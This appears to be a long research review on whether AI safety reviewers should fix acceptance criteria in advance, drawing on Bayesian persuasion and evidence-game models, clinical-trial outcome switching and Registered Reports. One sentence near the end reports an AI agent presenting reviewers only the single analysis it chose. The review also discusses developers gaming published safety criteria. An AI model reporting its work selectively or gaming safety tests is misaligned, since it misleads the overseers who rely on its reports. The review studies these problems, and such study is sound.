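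*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts that someone who knows a statement should ignore evidence against it, if their overriding aim is to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones. It softens this conclusion by distinguishing two senses of "should". In one sense, a gravely ill woman should drink the unrecognized cure in front of her, although nothing she knows gives her a reason to. Someone who knows a statement should ignore the evidence in this same sense, whether or not they can tell that they should.

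To a reviewer, knowing that a system is unsafe can feel the same as being wrongly sure of it. A reviewer who reasons "the applicant's AI is a brilliant persuader, so its arguments are misleading" will reject every safe system along with the unsafe ones. A developer who is sure its model is safe can likewise resolve to treat every bad test result as a flaw in the test.

A reviewer can commit to acceptance criteria without knowing the answer beforehand or dismissing evidence because of the side it supports, but only if some obtainable result would lead to approval. A rule that rejects all safety cases written with AI would fail this condition, as would a criterion that no system could meet, however scientific its wording.

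### What selective evidence costs a perfect reasoner

Fixing criteria in advance can also help reviewers who reason flawlessly, because the applicant decides what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. The law requires him to report everything he finds, but he chooses which investigation to conduct, and the judge knows how he chose it.

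The same numbers apply to safety cases if 30 of 100 systems are safe and the reviewer approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. An investigation that fully revealed which systems are safe would win approval for only those 30. The applicants can win more approvals with a test that every safe system passes and that three in seven unsafe ones also pass. Then 30 safe and 30 unsafe systems pass, so a system that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being safe. The reviewer approves all 60, and half of the approvals are wrong even though nobody lied and the reviewer reasoned correctly.

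This is consistent with Good's theorem. The reviewer makes 70 correct decisions (30 approvals and 40 rejections), the same number as by rejecting everyone. The reviewer is no worse off for having the information, but only the applicants benefited from it. No investigation can get more than 60 systems past this reviewer, because the later probabilities must average the original 30%, as in van Fraassen's principle, and 60 systems at 50% with 40 at zero already do.

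The result changes if the reviewer commits to a higher threshold. The applicants still do best by choosing the weakest test that satisfies the reviewer, but a higher threshold makes that test more informative. The arithmetic below assumes that research is free.

| Probability of safety required for approval | Systems approved, out of 100 | Unsafe systems approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
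| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A reviewer who demands proof therefore approves the 30 safe systems and no others. To get this result, the reviewer has to refuse a system with an 80% chance of being safe, even though approving it would be the better choice once no more evidence will arrive.

### Why the best commitment can be lenient

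*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) drops the large assumption that research is free. In its model, an applicant pays for research bit by bit, everyone sees the results, and the shared estimate of the system's quality rises or falls with them. The applicant gains a fixed amount from approval, whether the system is good or bad. The reviewer gains from approving a good system and loses from approving a bad one, but pays nothing for the research. The applicant may give up at any moment.

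Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways to organize the decision.

| Arrangement | Estimate needed for approval | When the applicant gives up after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant makes one take-it-or-leave-it request | Lowest: the reviewer is indifferent between approving and rejecting | Latest |
| The reviewer commits to a standard at the start | In between | In between |
| The reviewer can always ask for more research | Highest | Earliest |

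If research is free and delay does no harm, a reviewer who can keep asking for more evidence does as well as one who commits to criteria in advance. Both end up with complete information and make no errors. The decision-maker in the prosecutor example is therefore in a weak position because they have to decide on whatever the prosecutor presents. Being able to ask for more evidence would fix this without any commitment.

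Once research costs money, commitment helps, and the best standard to commit to is lower than the one an uncommitted reviewer would apply. An invented example shows why. Approval is worth $10 million to each of 100 developers. Thirty of their systems are safe, but the developers don't know which. A quick study costs $2 million per system, and all 30 safe systems and 10 of the unsafe ones pass it. A follow-up costs another $3 million per system and identifies those 10.

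Suppose the reviewer has made no promise. After a successful quick study, the system has a 75% chance of being safe, and the reviewer will ask for the follow-up, which costs the reviewer nothing. Each developer foresees this and expects to earn $3 million (30% of $10 million) but spend $3.2 million ($2 million plus a 40% chance of paying another $3 million), so it doesn't do the research. With no evidence, the reviewer rejects everyone and is right 70 times out of 100. If the reviewer instead promises to approve any system that passes the quick study, each developer expects to earn $4 million and spend $2 million, so it does the research, and the reviewer is right 90 times.

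In Henry and Ottaviani's model, both sides gain if the reviewer commits to a standard slightly lower than the one an uncommitted reviewer would choose. The slight reduction does the reviewer almost no harm, because the higher standard was already the best response to the applicant's behavior. But it encourages the applicant to continue the research a little longer after bad news, which benefits the reviewer. The commitment has to be binding because when the estimate reaches the promised standard, the reviewer will want to ask for more evidence.

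An even better policy, which Henry and Ottaviani credit to McClellan, starts with a fixed standard and lowers it in steps as bad results accumulate, to keep the applicant from giving up. The standard never falls so low that approval would be expected to do more harm than good. To an outsider, the reviewer would look just like one whom the applicant was wearing down, even though the reviewer planned the concessions before seeing any results.

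Research costs also change which arrangement is best for society. Every arrangement leads applicants to abandon some good systems too early, and a higher standard makes this worse. Henry and Ottaviani find that above a certain cost of research, the take-it-or-leave-it request produces more total welfare than a committed reviewer does. If delay is harmful enough, this is true even when research is cheap.

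That finding is weaker support for letting AI developers set the terms than it may seem, because total welfare here is the sum of the applicant's and the reviewer's payoffs. If the system starts out too doubtful to approve, a take-it-or-leave-it request gives the reviewer no gain on average, as in the prosecutor's case, so the advantage is entirely the applicant's profits and savings. Someone who gives those less weight than public safety can reach a different ranking. Henry and Ottaviani also consider a reviewer who takes the cost of research into account. In some cases, that reviewer should commit to a stricter standard than an uncommitted one would use, to discourage wasteful trials of unpromising products.

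### When the applicant can improve its score

Henry and Ottaviani's applicant can stop the research but can't tamper with the results. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, study an applicant who can. A manager tests a job candidate, who knows whether she is fit for the job. Fit or not, she can make a hidden effort that raises her expected score without making her fitter. This effort helps to reveal the truth if she is fit and hides it if she isn't. The manager announces a passing score before the candidate decides how hard to try.

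Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun call a passing score harsh if it is above the level the manager would choose after the candidate's effort is fixed, and soft if it is below. Which is better depends on the manager's starting opinion and on whose effort matters more.

| Main effect of the announced standard | Candidate is probably unfit | Candidate is probably fit |
|---|---|---|
| It changes how hard unfit candidates try to look good | Harsh | Soft |
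| It changes how hard fit candidates try to prove themselves | Soft | Harsh |

The top row reflects how raising the passing score changes the incentive to cheat. When the score is already high, raising it makes cheating less worthwhile, since even a large effort will probably fail. When it is low, raising it gives an unfit candidate who might have passed without cheating a reason to cheat. A manager who expects most candidates to be unfit would set a high score anyway and should set it higher still. Managers who expect most to be fit should set it lower than they otherwise would.

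A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, which places it in the left-hand column. A harsh threshold is then right if developers mostly respond to published criteria by gaming them. If the criteria mainly affect how hard developers of safe systems work to demonstrate safety, too harsh a threshold will discourage them from producing the evidence the reviewer needs. The model can't show which response is stronger among AI developers. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun cite a model by Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda, based on different assumptions, in which the committed standard is always harsh.

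This model also treats effort as pure waste, which leaves out the important possibility that a developer who reads the criteria will respond by making the system safer. Taylor and Yildirim, whom Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun also discuss, let effort improve the thing under test. In their model, the best standard to commit to in advance is strict for people who can improve easily and lenient for those who find it difficult.

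Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun find that a hiring manager can usually do better than a fixed passing score by asking candidates whether they are fit and testing only those who say yes. But unfit candidates will admit it only if they are as likely to get the job by being honest as by lying, so the manager has to hire some of those who admit it. An employer might accept that, but a safety reviewer can hardly approve a system whose developer has said it is unsafe.

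### When commitment adds nothing

A reviewer who thinks clearly sometimes gains nothing from committing to acceptance criteria in advance. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, prove this for a class of situations in which one side can hide evidence but can't forge it.

In their example, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. There is a 50% chance that the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average, a 25% chance that he has good news and is worth 90, and a 25% chance that he has bad news and is worth 30. If the dean decides after hearing from him, a professor with good news shows it and gets 90, while one with bad news keeps quiet. The dean knows this and pays silent professors 50, the average worth of those with bad news or no evidence.

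The best salary schedule the dean could announce in advance is the one the dean would have arrived at without announcing anything. To get professors to reveal bad news, the dean would have to pay more for bad news than for silence. But professors with bad news are worth less than those with nothing to show, so any such schedule would move salaries further from the right amounts.

The proof requires that the person with the evidence always wants a higher reward, whatever the evidence shows. He must also be able to reveal everything he has, and do so when hiding part of it would gain him nothing. Finally, the evaluator must be able to adjust the reward by small amounts, which is impossible in a review that ends in approval or rejection. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that with a limited set of possible decisions, the kind of equilibrium Hart and colleagues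 rely on may not exist.

In Jiang's example, a manufacturer wants the Federal Aviation Administration to certify an aircraft. Half of all designs are bad, and two-thirds of the time the maker of a bad design has evidence of this, such as failures in test flights, which it may keep to itself. Approving a good design is worth 1 to the regulator and approving a bad one is worth −2, so approval makes sense only if the design has at least a two-thirds chance of being good. If makers hide their bad evidence, a design whose maker stays silent still has only a one-half chance of being good, and the regulator rejects every design.

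Committing to a decision rule would not help this regulator. A promise to approve all makers that report no problems would mean approving every design, for an average loss of 0.5. Requiring makers to hand over their test results would help a great deal, because a clean record would then mean a 75% chance that the design is good. The regulator could approve two-thirds of all designs, for an average gain of about 0.17. In this case, arranging for an outside laboratory to report every result is worth more than fixing the decision rule in advance.

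Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, reach a similar conclusion about commitment for decisions with two outcomes. In one of their examples, five independent facts each have an even chance of favoring the applicant. The reviewer wants to approve if at least three do, but the applicant has time to present only two. If the reviewer approves whenever the applicant presents two favorable facts, the decision is wrong in the 10 of 32 possible cases where exactly two facts are favorable.

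The reviewer can do better by dividing the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, and approving only if both favorable facts presented come from the same group. Any three favorable facts include two from one group, so an applicant who deserves approval can always get it. An undeserving applicant succeeds in only 4 cases, and no rule does better. This is a strong argument for deciding beforehand which evidence will count, since the same two facts are weaker evidence when an interested party picked them freely.

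Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that with finitely many possible situations and only two decisions, a rational reviewer could still want to follow the best rule after hearing the evidence. Even then, commitment has some use because the game may have other, worse equilibria, as Hart and colleagues note. If the rule is published, both sides know which equilibrium to expect.

Commitment can become essential when the reviewer has three options instead of two. Glazer and Rubinstein give an abstract example that fits safety review fairly well. Suppose 40% of systems should get full release, while the other 60% have a flaw and should be released with restrictions. The developer of a flawed system can document the flaw or hide it. The reviewer gains 1 for the right kind of release, loses 1 for the wrong kind and gets 0 for a rejection. Every developer prefers full release to restricted release,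 and restricted release to rejection.

The best rule grants restricted release to developers who document a flaw and rejects everyone else. Developers of flawed systems then report their flaws, and the reviewer's average payoff is 0.6. But this means every developer who reports no flaw has a flawless system, which the reviewer will want to release. Once developers expect that, those with flawed systems stop reporting the flaws, and the reviewer's average payoff is at most 0.2. To get the higher payoff, the reviewer would have to be bound to reject systems that everybody knows are flawless, which would be very hard to defend in public.

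### Commitment in the laboratory

The result of Hart and colleagues did not hold when Osun and Ozbay, in *Evidence Games*, had real people play a simple game of this kind with and without commitment. A summary of the experiment reports that commitment led to more accurate evaluations and higher rewards for the people with the evidence. Osun and Ozbay's explanation is that many people dislike lying. Some reveal bad news even when silence would earn them more, and an evaluator who can commit to a schedule can take advantage of this. A safety reviewer could count on the same benefit only from applicants who share that dislike.

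Other experiments test other parts of the theory. Henry and Ottaviani cite one by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey that supports a key step in their model, that people who pay for research tend to give up sooner when approval takes more evidence. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego let the sender of information make the commitment, as the prosecutor does when he settles on an investigation. Their participants broadly followed the theory, but some senders reacted too little to being committed, and they revealed too much when the receiver could verify their information and too little when the receiver couldn't. These experiments are about which information people disclose, and they don't measure what happens when one side is much better at arguing.

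### If reviewers don't update correctly

The reviewers in all of these models know what the applicant wants, allow for how it chose its evidence, and draw exactly the conclusions that the evidence supports, so a persuasive argument can't mislead them. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention work on less rational people but argue that economists should first understand how to persuade a rational person. The case for binding reviewers against a persuasive AI rests on the assumption that reviewers can be misled, so the results of these models don't automatically apply.

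The limit of 60 approvals depends on the reviewer being rational, because a rational reviewer's later opinions must average out to the original 30%. A reviewer whom the applicant can talk into believing almost anything has no such limit and might approve all 100 systems, 70 of them unsafe. That is worse than the worst case for a perfect reasoner, in which half of the approvals are wrong.

Henry and Ottaviani's argument for leniency doesn't apply here either. Their reviewer needs a binding commitment to avoid asking for too much evidence. The worry about persuasive safety cases is that the reviewer would accept too little, so the right commitment may well be stricter than the standard the reviewer would otherwise apply.

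The proofs that commitment adds nothing also depend on correct updating. Suppose Jiang's regulator takes silence at face value, forgetting that makers hide bad news. It will put the chance of a good design at 75% and approve everything, losing 0.5 on average. If it foresees this error, it gains by committing to reject any design whose maker supplies only evidence of its own choosing. Geanakoplos, cited by Ahmed and Salow, lists taking a signal at face value among the imperfections that make Good's theorem fail.

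The results about applicants are more robust because they depend on the applicant's reasoning, not the reviewer's. As long as a developer believes the reviewer will keep the commitment, it will still abandon expensive research sooner if it expects a higher threshold, and its incentive to game a test will still depend on how far it is from passing. A reviewer who can't trust their own later judgment therefore still has to consider how a threshold will affect the supply of evidence.

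Fixing the criteria in advance also preserves the benefit of demanding proof, as long as the reviewer is thinking clearly when setting them, even if not later, and can tell whether the result meets them without relying on the applicant's account. If the criterion is based on a count of failures from an outside laboratory, a reviewer who is easy to persuade will make the same decision as one who isn't, but a vaguely worded standard doesn't provide this protection.

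## Did fixing endpoints in advance change what clinical trials found?

Medical researchers have been naming their endpoints in public registries for more than twenty years. The main argument for this is that researchers who choose an endpoint after seeing the data can pick a fluke. A useless drug tested on ten independent endpoints at the 5% level has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one significant result. Some of those flukes would make the drug look harmful, but the chance of at least one apparent benefit is still about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰), roughly nine times the 2.5% chance with one endpoint named in advance.

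Researchers also have plenty of choice within a single endpoint if its definition is left open. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the estimated reduction in the odds of bleeding ranged from 6% to 77%, and the p-value from 0.89 to below 0.001. The original researchers could have picked their definition for its result, though the reanalysis did not establish that they did.

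### How registration became a requirement

The first US law on trial registration was meant to help people find out about trials, not to fix endpoints in advance. In 1997, Congress told the National Institutes of Health to set up a public list of drug trials for serious or life-threatening diseases, according to the registry's official history, *History, Policies, and Laws*. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on February 29, 2000. The National Library of Medicine, which runs it, announced it in *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000) as a way for patients, families and health workers to find out about trials. *Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov* notes that the primary outcome was still an optional field in June 2007.

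In ICMJE's 2004 statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, 11 journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The registry entry had to define the primary and secondary outcomes. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005, and researchers had until September 13 of that year to register older trials.

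Early compliance was inconsistent. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* examined 152 trials from these journals and found that researchers had registered 78% of them after the trials began. The primary outcome field was initially empty in 39% of the registry entries, although the information usually appeared elsewhere in the entry.

A second US law, in 2007, extended the duty to register trials to more kinds of study, required researchers to submit summary results and set fines of up to $10,000 a day. It still lets them register up to 21 days after the first participant enrolls.

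### Fifty-five heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for a change in results around the time the registry opened. They collected the 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012. A trial counted as large if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year.

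| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

Of the 30 earlier trials, 57% reported a benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 later trials (p = 0.0005). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

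Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier researchers were freer to choose which outcome to present as the main one. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome, while all the later ones did. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to present those results as the main ones, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the two trials that did succeed are among the 12. That is close to the rate before 2000.

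They considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** A new drug has a harder time against an effective rival than against a placebo. But the share of trials with a placebo hardly changed, from 60% to 64%.
- **Industry money.** Companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results, if anything.
- **Unpublished failures.** If researchers hide null results, the published record looks too positive, which is the opposite of what happened after 2000. An earlier analysis had also found that 97% of NHLBI trials of this size reached publication.
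- **Better measurement.** More precise trials should find real benefits more easily.
- **Weaker drugs.** Fewer new heart drugs were reaching the market, but nearly all of these trials tested treatments that regulators had already approved.

Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and it may prefer to test treatments whose value is uncertain.

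Scientific American (2015) reported a related suggestion that the early trials had picked the "low-hanging fruit". The list of trials gives this some support. Three early successes tested beta-blockers after heart attacks, treatment for high blood pressure and a drug for weakened hearts. Their primary outcome was death from all causes, which leaves researchers little room to choose a favorable definition.

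The endpoints on the list also changed. Of the 30 early trials, 16 measured an intermediate sign such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. These signs are generally easier to improve than survival. But the change in endpoints can't explain the whole drop, because among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

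In this sample, no early trial was registered before publication and every later one was, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal. Registration before publication is also a weak form of commitment. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry did not exist, and two of them were published in the year it opened. The researchers on these eighteen trials may well have fixed their endpoints early in private protocols, but the registry cannot have held them to those endpoints from the start.

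### How often the endpoint changed anyway

Registering an endpoint accomplishes little if nobody compares the published paper with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the two for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors declared the change in the paper.

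The researchers had planned 97 primary outcomes and reported 74 of them (76%) as primary in the papers. Thirteen trials left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether. The papers also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors did not identify as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the standard.

The team wrote a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they used their own judgment about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. The journals had required authors to commit to endpoints, but remained free to accept papers that departed from them.

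COMPare looked for the last plan researchers wrote before their trial began. Researchers can edit a registry entry at any time, so a reader who checks only the current version can miss a change. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the full edit history of 1,746 trials at German university hospitals and compared 292 of them with the published papers. In 55% of the 292, the primary outcome changed at some point. In 23% of the 292, the change was major, meaning researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. Only 2 of the 161 papers on trials with a change mentioned it. In 14% of trials, the latest entry matched the paper and only the edit history showed the change.

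More recent audits show how much the answer depends on which documents the auditors compare. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) covers drug trials from the pandemic. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) compares final registry entries with papers. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, by Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), compares the first registry entry with the latest.

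| Field | Trials | Primary outcome changed within the registry | Primary outcome changed between last entry and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| German university hospitals | 1,746 (292 for papers) | 23% | 41% |
| COVID-19 drugs | 122 | 71% | 7% |
| Transfusion medicine | 45 | – | 18% |
| Sleep disorders | 54 | 83% | – |

Anyone who compared the COVID-19 papers with the final registry entries would have concluded that researchers had mostly kept to their plans.

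Many of these changes are harmless. In the sleep trials, the most common kind of edit made an outcome's definition clearer or more specific. But Forbes and colleagues rated 48% of the trials as having a change to a primary outcome that could alter how readers interpret the results. Of the 51 trials with a substantive change of any kind, 61% had changes recorded after data collection for the primary outcome had ended, and another 37% had changes recorded after publication. In 90%, the researchers disclosed none of the changes. They may have decided on some changes earlier and been slow to update the registry, but readers can't tell when the decisions were made.

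When auditors can determine the direction of a change, it often favors a statistically significant result. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 19 of 23 such changes did so, and another in which 54 of 82 did. They also cite an analysis of 389 trials, which found that trials with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects. The evidence is inconsistent on whether industry involvement is linked to more changes. In the German trials, a mismatch was more likely when a company was the sponsor, but the sleep trials with industry funding were less likely to have a serious change.

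### Is registration enough without an analysis plan?

Comparing trials from the same period is more informative than comparing trials from before and after 2000. If researchers adjust disappointing results until they are significant, there should be too many results that are just significant at the 5% level and too few that just miss it. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for this pattern in 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 drug trials. They found a jump at the threshold among trials registered after they had started, but none among trials registered on time. The difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor. For secondary outcomes, which matter less, neither group showed a jump.

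Other evidence is less encouraging. Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no sign that the journals' registration rule had reduced publication bias in medicine. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration made a detectable difference only when it was accompanied by a pre-analysis plan, which spells out the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them.

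Brodeur and colleagues found in their 2022 working paper that, among results close to the 5% threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in registered trials with a detailed plan than in those without one. Publication also depended less on the result. A significant finding was 1.38 times as likely as a nonsignificant one to be published if the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely if it had only a registration. Researchers who write detailed plans may be more careful in other ways, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

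The difference between medicine and economics may arise because a bare registration restricts a clinical trial more than an economics study. The trials in COMPare had 1.4 planned primary outcomes on average, so naming them ruled out most of the alternatives. The economics articles reported about 51 test statistics each, and a short registry entry leaves many ways to produce and present them. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as registered if the entry appeared at any time before the trial ended, while Decker and Ottaviani required it by the start. All these tests detect only crowding near the threshold, so they would miss a researcher who swapped a failed endpoint for one that succeeded by a wide margin.

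### The critics' case

Some psychologists doubt that preregistration makes findings more credible. In *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, Mark Rubin reviews 17 reasons for thinking that it does. He thinks readers should ask whether the hypothesis has a clear rationale, whether the data are open and whether the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses, all of which they can check without knowing what the researchers originally planned. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that if a theory is too vague to imply a prediction, writing one down early does not make the experiment a good test of the theory.

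The encyclopedia article *Clinical trials registry* mentions another worry, that the practice may discourage researchers from exploring their data. They could then miss real benefits. Twelve of the later heart trials found benefits on measures that nobody had named as primary, and some of those benefits may have been real.

Daniël Lakens defends preregistration on the narrower ground that it lets others judge how severe a test was. LIMSWiki's *Clinical trials registry* gives the same goal. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. The useless drug in the example has only a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a trial with one fixed endpoint, so that trial is severe. With a free choice among ten endpoints, the chance is 22%. Either trial could produce a published p-value of 0.03, and without a record of the plan, a reader could not tell which kind of trial it came from.

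Readers could also see the difference under Rubin's alternative if they received the complete data, because they could look at the other nine endpoints themselves. For a safety case, reviewers would need every test the developer had run. The statisticians in Miao and colleagues' experiment saw only the one analysis an AI agent had chosen to report, and they mostly found no major error in it. Even with complete data, a reviewer could not judge whether to accept the developer's excuse for a bad result without a decision rule set before the result came in. The case for fixing criteria is therefore stronger in safety review than in the research Rubin and Szollosi have in mind.

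### What carries over to safety cases

The lessons from the audits apply directly to safety cases. Someone other than the applicant should hold the criteria and keep every version of them, and someone should be assigned to compare the submission with the version in force before testing began. COMPare spent between one and seven hours per trial on this comparison. The reviewer also has to act on what the comparison shows, which the journals mostly did not do. This is the reason for the agreements that bind regulators as well as applicants.

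Other features of a trial are harder to reproduce in a safety case. Death needs little interpretation, but "usable help" from a chatbot is as open to definition as bleeding was. A developer also can't wait for a catastrophe and count the victims, so it has to measure a stand-in, and stand-ins have misled medical researchers before. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of Kaplan and Irvin's 55 trials, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. The drugs would have passed if the endpoint fixed in advance had been a reduction in irregular heartbeats.

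A trial's comparison group also rules out many excuses. Faulty hospital equipment affects treated and untreated patients alike, so the difference between them is still informative. A count of a chatbot's failures usually has no comparison group, so when the company blames badly worded questions, the reviewer has to judge that explanation on its merits. Running the same questions on an earlier model that the reviewer already understands would help, because bad wording should affect both models.

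AI tests are much quicker and cheaper to repeat than clinical trials. An outside laboratory can rerun a test in days, while a large heart trial takes years. But a developer can also keep testing in private until the system passes, which no sponsor could afford to do with a trial that costs more than $500,000 a year. Evidence also accumulates more slowly across safety cases, because each new AI model is a different system, while a repeated trial tests the same drug.

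Another difference is that careless testing tends to make a drug fail, because the trial misses a real benefit, but tends to make an AI system pass, because the search misses dangerous behavior. Acceptance criteria for an AI system therefore have to specify how hard the testers must look, for instance by requiring them to find faults that the reviewer has planted in a copy of the model.

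## What happens when the reviewers themselves are bound in advance?

The medical journals in the COMPare audit bound researchers but not their own editors. Two other arrangements bind the reviewer too. In a Registered Report, a scientific journal promises, before anyone knows a study's results, to publish it. In a Special Protocol Assessment, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees with a company on the design of a drug trial before the first patient enrolls, and federal law restricts how the agency can back out.

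### Journals that accept a study before it has results

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1966 that journals judge research by its procedures alone. A parapsychology journal worked this way from 1976 to 1992, and psychology journals revived the idea in 2013, as Chambers and Tzavella recount in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (2022). More than 300 journals now offer Registered Reports, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a 2025 guide.

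A Registered Report goes through review twice. At Stage 1, the researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Editors have wide freedom at this point. They can ask for a larger sample, or turn the study down because the question is unimportant. If they are satisfied, they grant in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the finished paper whether or not the hypotheses turn out to be right. The researchers then run the study and return with the full paper for Stage 2, when editors can reject it for only a few reasons:

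- **The researchers departed from the plan.** Under the policy in PsychOpen's *Registered Reports*, editors may revoke the acceptance if the deviations are too strong. Taylor & Francis, a large publisher, warns authors in *Guidance on submitting a Registered Report* that even a deviation that seems minor could lead to rejection.
- **The conclusions go beyond the evidence.**
- **The study failed a quality check in the Stage 1 plan**, such as a check that participants really received the treatment. The check has to be independent of the main hypotheses, so that an editor can't use it to get rid of an unwelcome result.

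Editors can't reject the paper over its results or new doubts about the method. If a reviewer finds a flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1, the journal normally publishes the paper anyway and asks the authors to discuss the problem. It makes an exception only for a severe error, and only if the authors agree that the error was severe. A journal can accept that veto because readers can see the flaw and discount the paper. A safety reviewer could hardly give a developer the same veto over a finding that a test was broken.

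Journals seem to keep the promise. Christopher Chambers, one of the founders of Registered Reports, handles them at three journals and said that none of the three journals had rejected a paper at Stage 2.

### Fewer positive results

If researchers and journals normally favor successful studies, Registered Reports should contain more failures than standard papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) tested this by checking whether each psychology paper supported its first hypothesis. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) counted every hypothesis and drew the comparison papers from the same journals and years. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did the same for sport science. *Registered reports* (Wiseman and colleagues) counted statistically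 significant tests in the old parapsychology journal.

| Field | Measure | Registered Reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Scheel and colleagues) | First hypothesis supported | 44% of 71 papers | 96% of 152 papers |
| Psychology and health (O’Mahony) | Average share of hypotheses at least partly supported | 46% (140 papers) | 78% (241 papers) |
| Sport science (Tsai and colleagues) | All hypotheses supported | 54% (10 papers) | 79% (59 papers) |
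| Parapsychology (Wiseman and colleagues) | Tests significant | 8.4% (25 papers) | 28.4% (35 papers) |

The sport science result is the weakest. It includes only ten Registered Reports, so the difference for the first hypothesis alone (70% against 86%) could be due to chance.

Suppose that hypotheses in ordinary psychology research also succeed 44% of the time and that every success reaches print. For successes to make up 96% of published papers through selection alone, only about 3% of failures could reach print, since 44 / (44 + 56 × 0.033) ≈ 0.96. More plausibly, some researchers abandoned their failures and others turned them into successes by changing the analysis or the hypothesis.

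Chambers and Tzavella mention two other possible explanations. Researchers who are sure of publication may test riskier ideas, and the format may attract people who are already careful. The parapsychology figures count against the idea that riskier hypotheses explain the whole gap. If nobody has psychic powers, all the hypotheses in that journal were false, and about 5% of tests should have been significant by chance. That would be about 7 of the 131 tests in the Registered Reports and 12 of the 232 in the ordinary papers, but the actual numbers were 11 and 66.

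Preregistration alone, which binds the researchers but not the editor, may do less. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. It did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies, although earlier research had. Editors who still prefer positive results could produce this pattern, because preregistered studies with negative results would be hard to publish.

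O'Mahony expected hypotheses to be easier to identify in Registered Reports, which experts review before the study is run, than in ordinary papers, and found no difference. The comparison may favor ordinary papers, because their authors can write a clear hypothesis after seeing the data. But O'Mahony could not identify any hypothesis in 30 of the 170 Registered Reports in the full sample. Acceptance criteria could pass a similar review and still be too vague to bind anyone.

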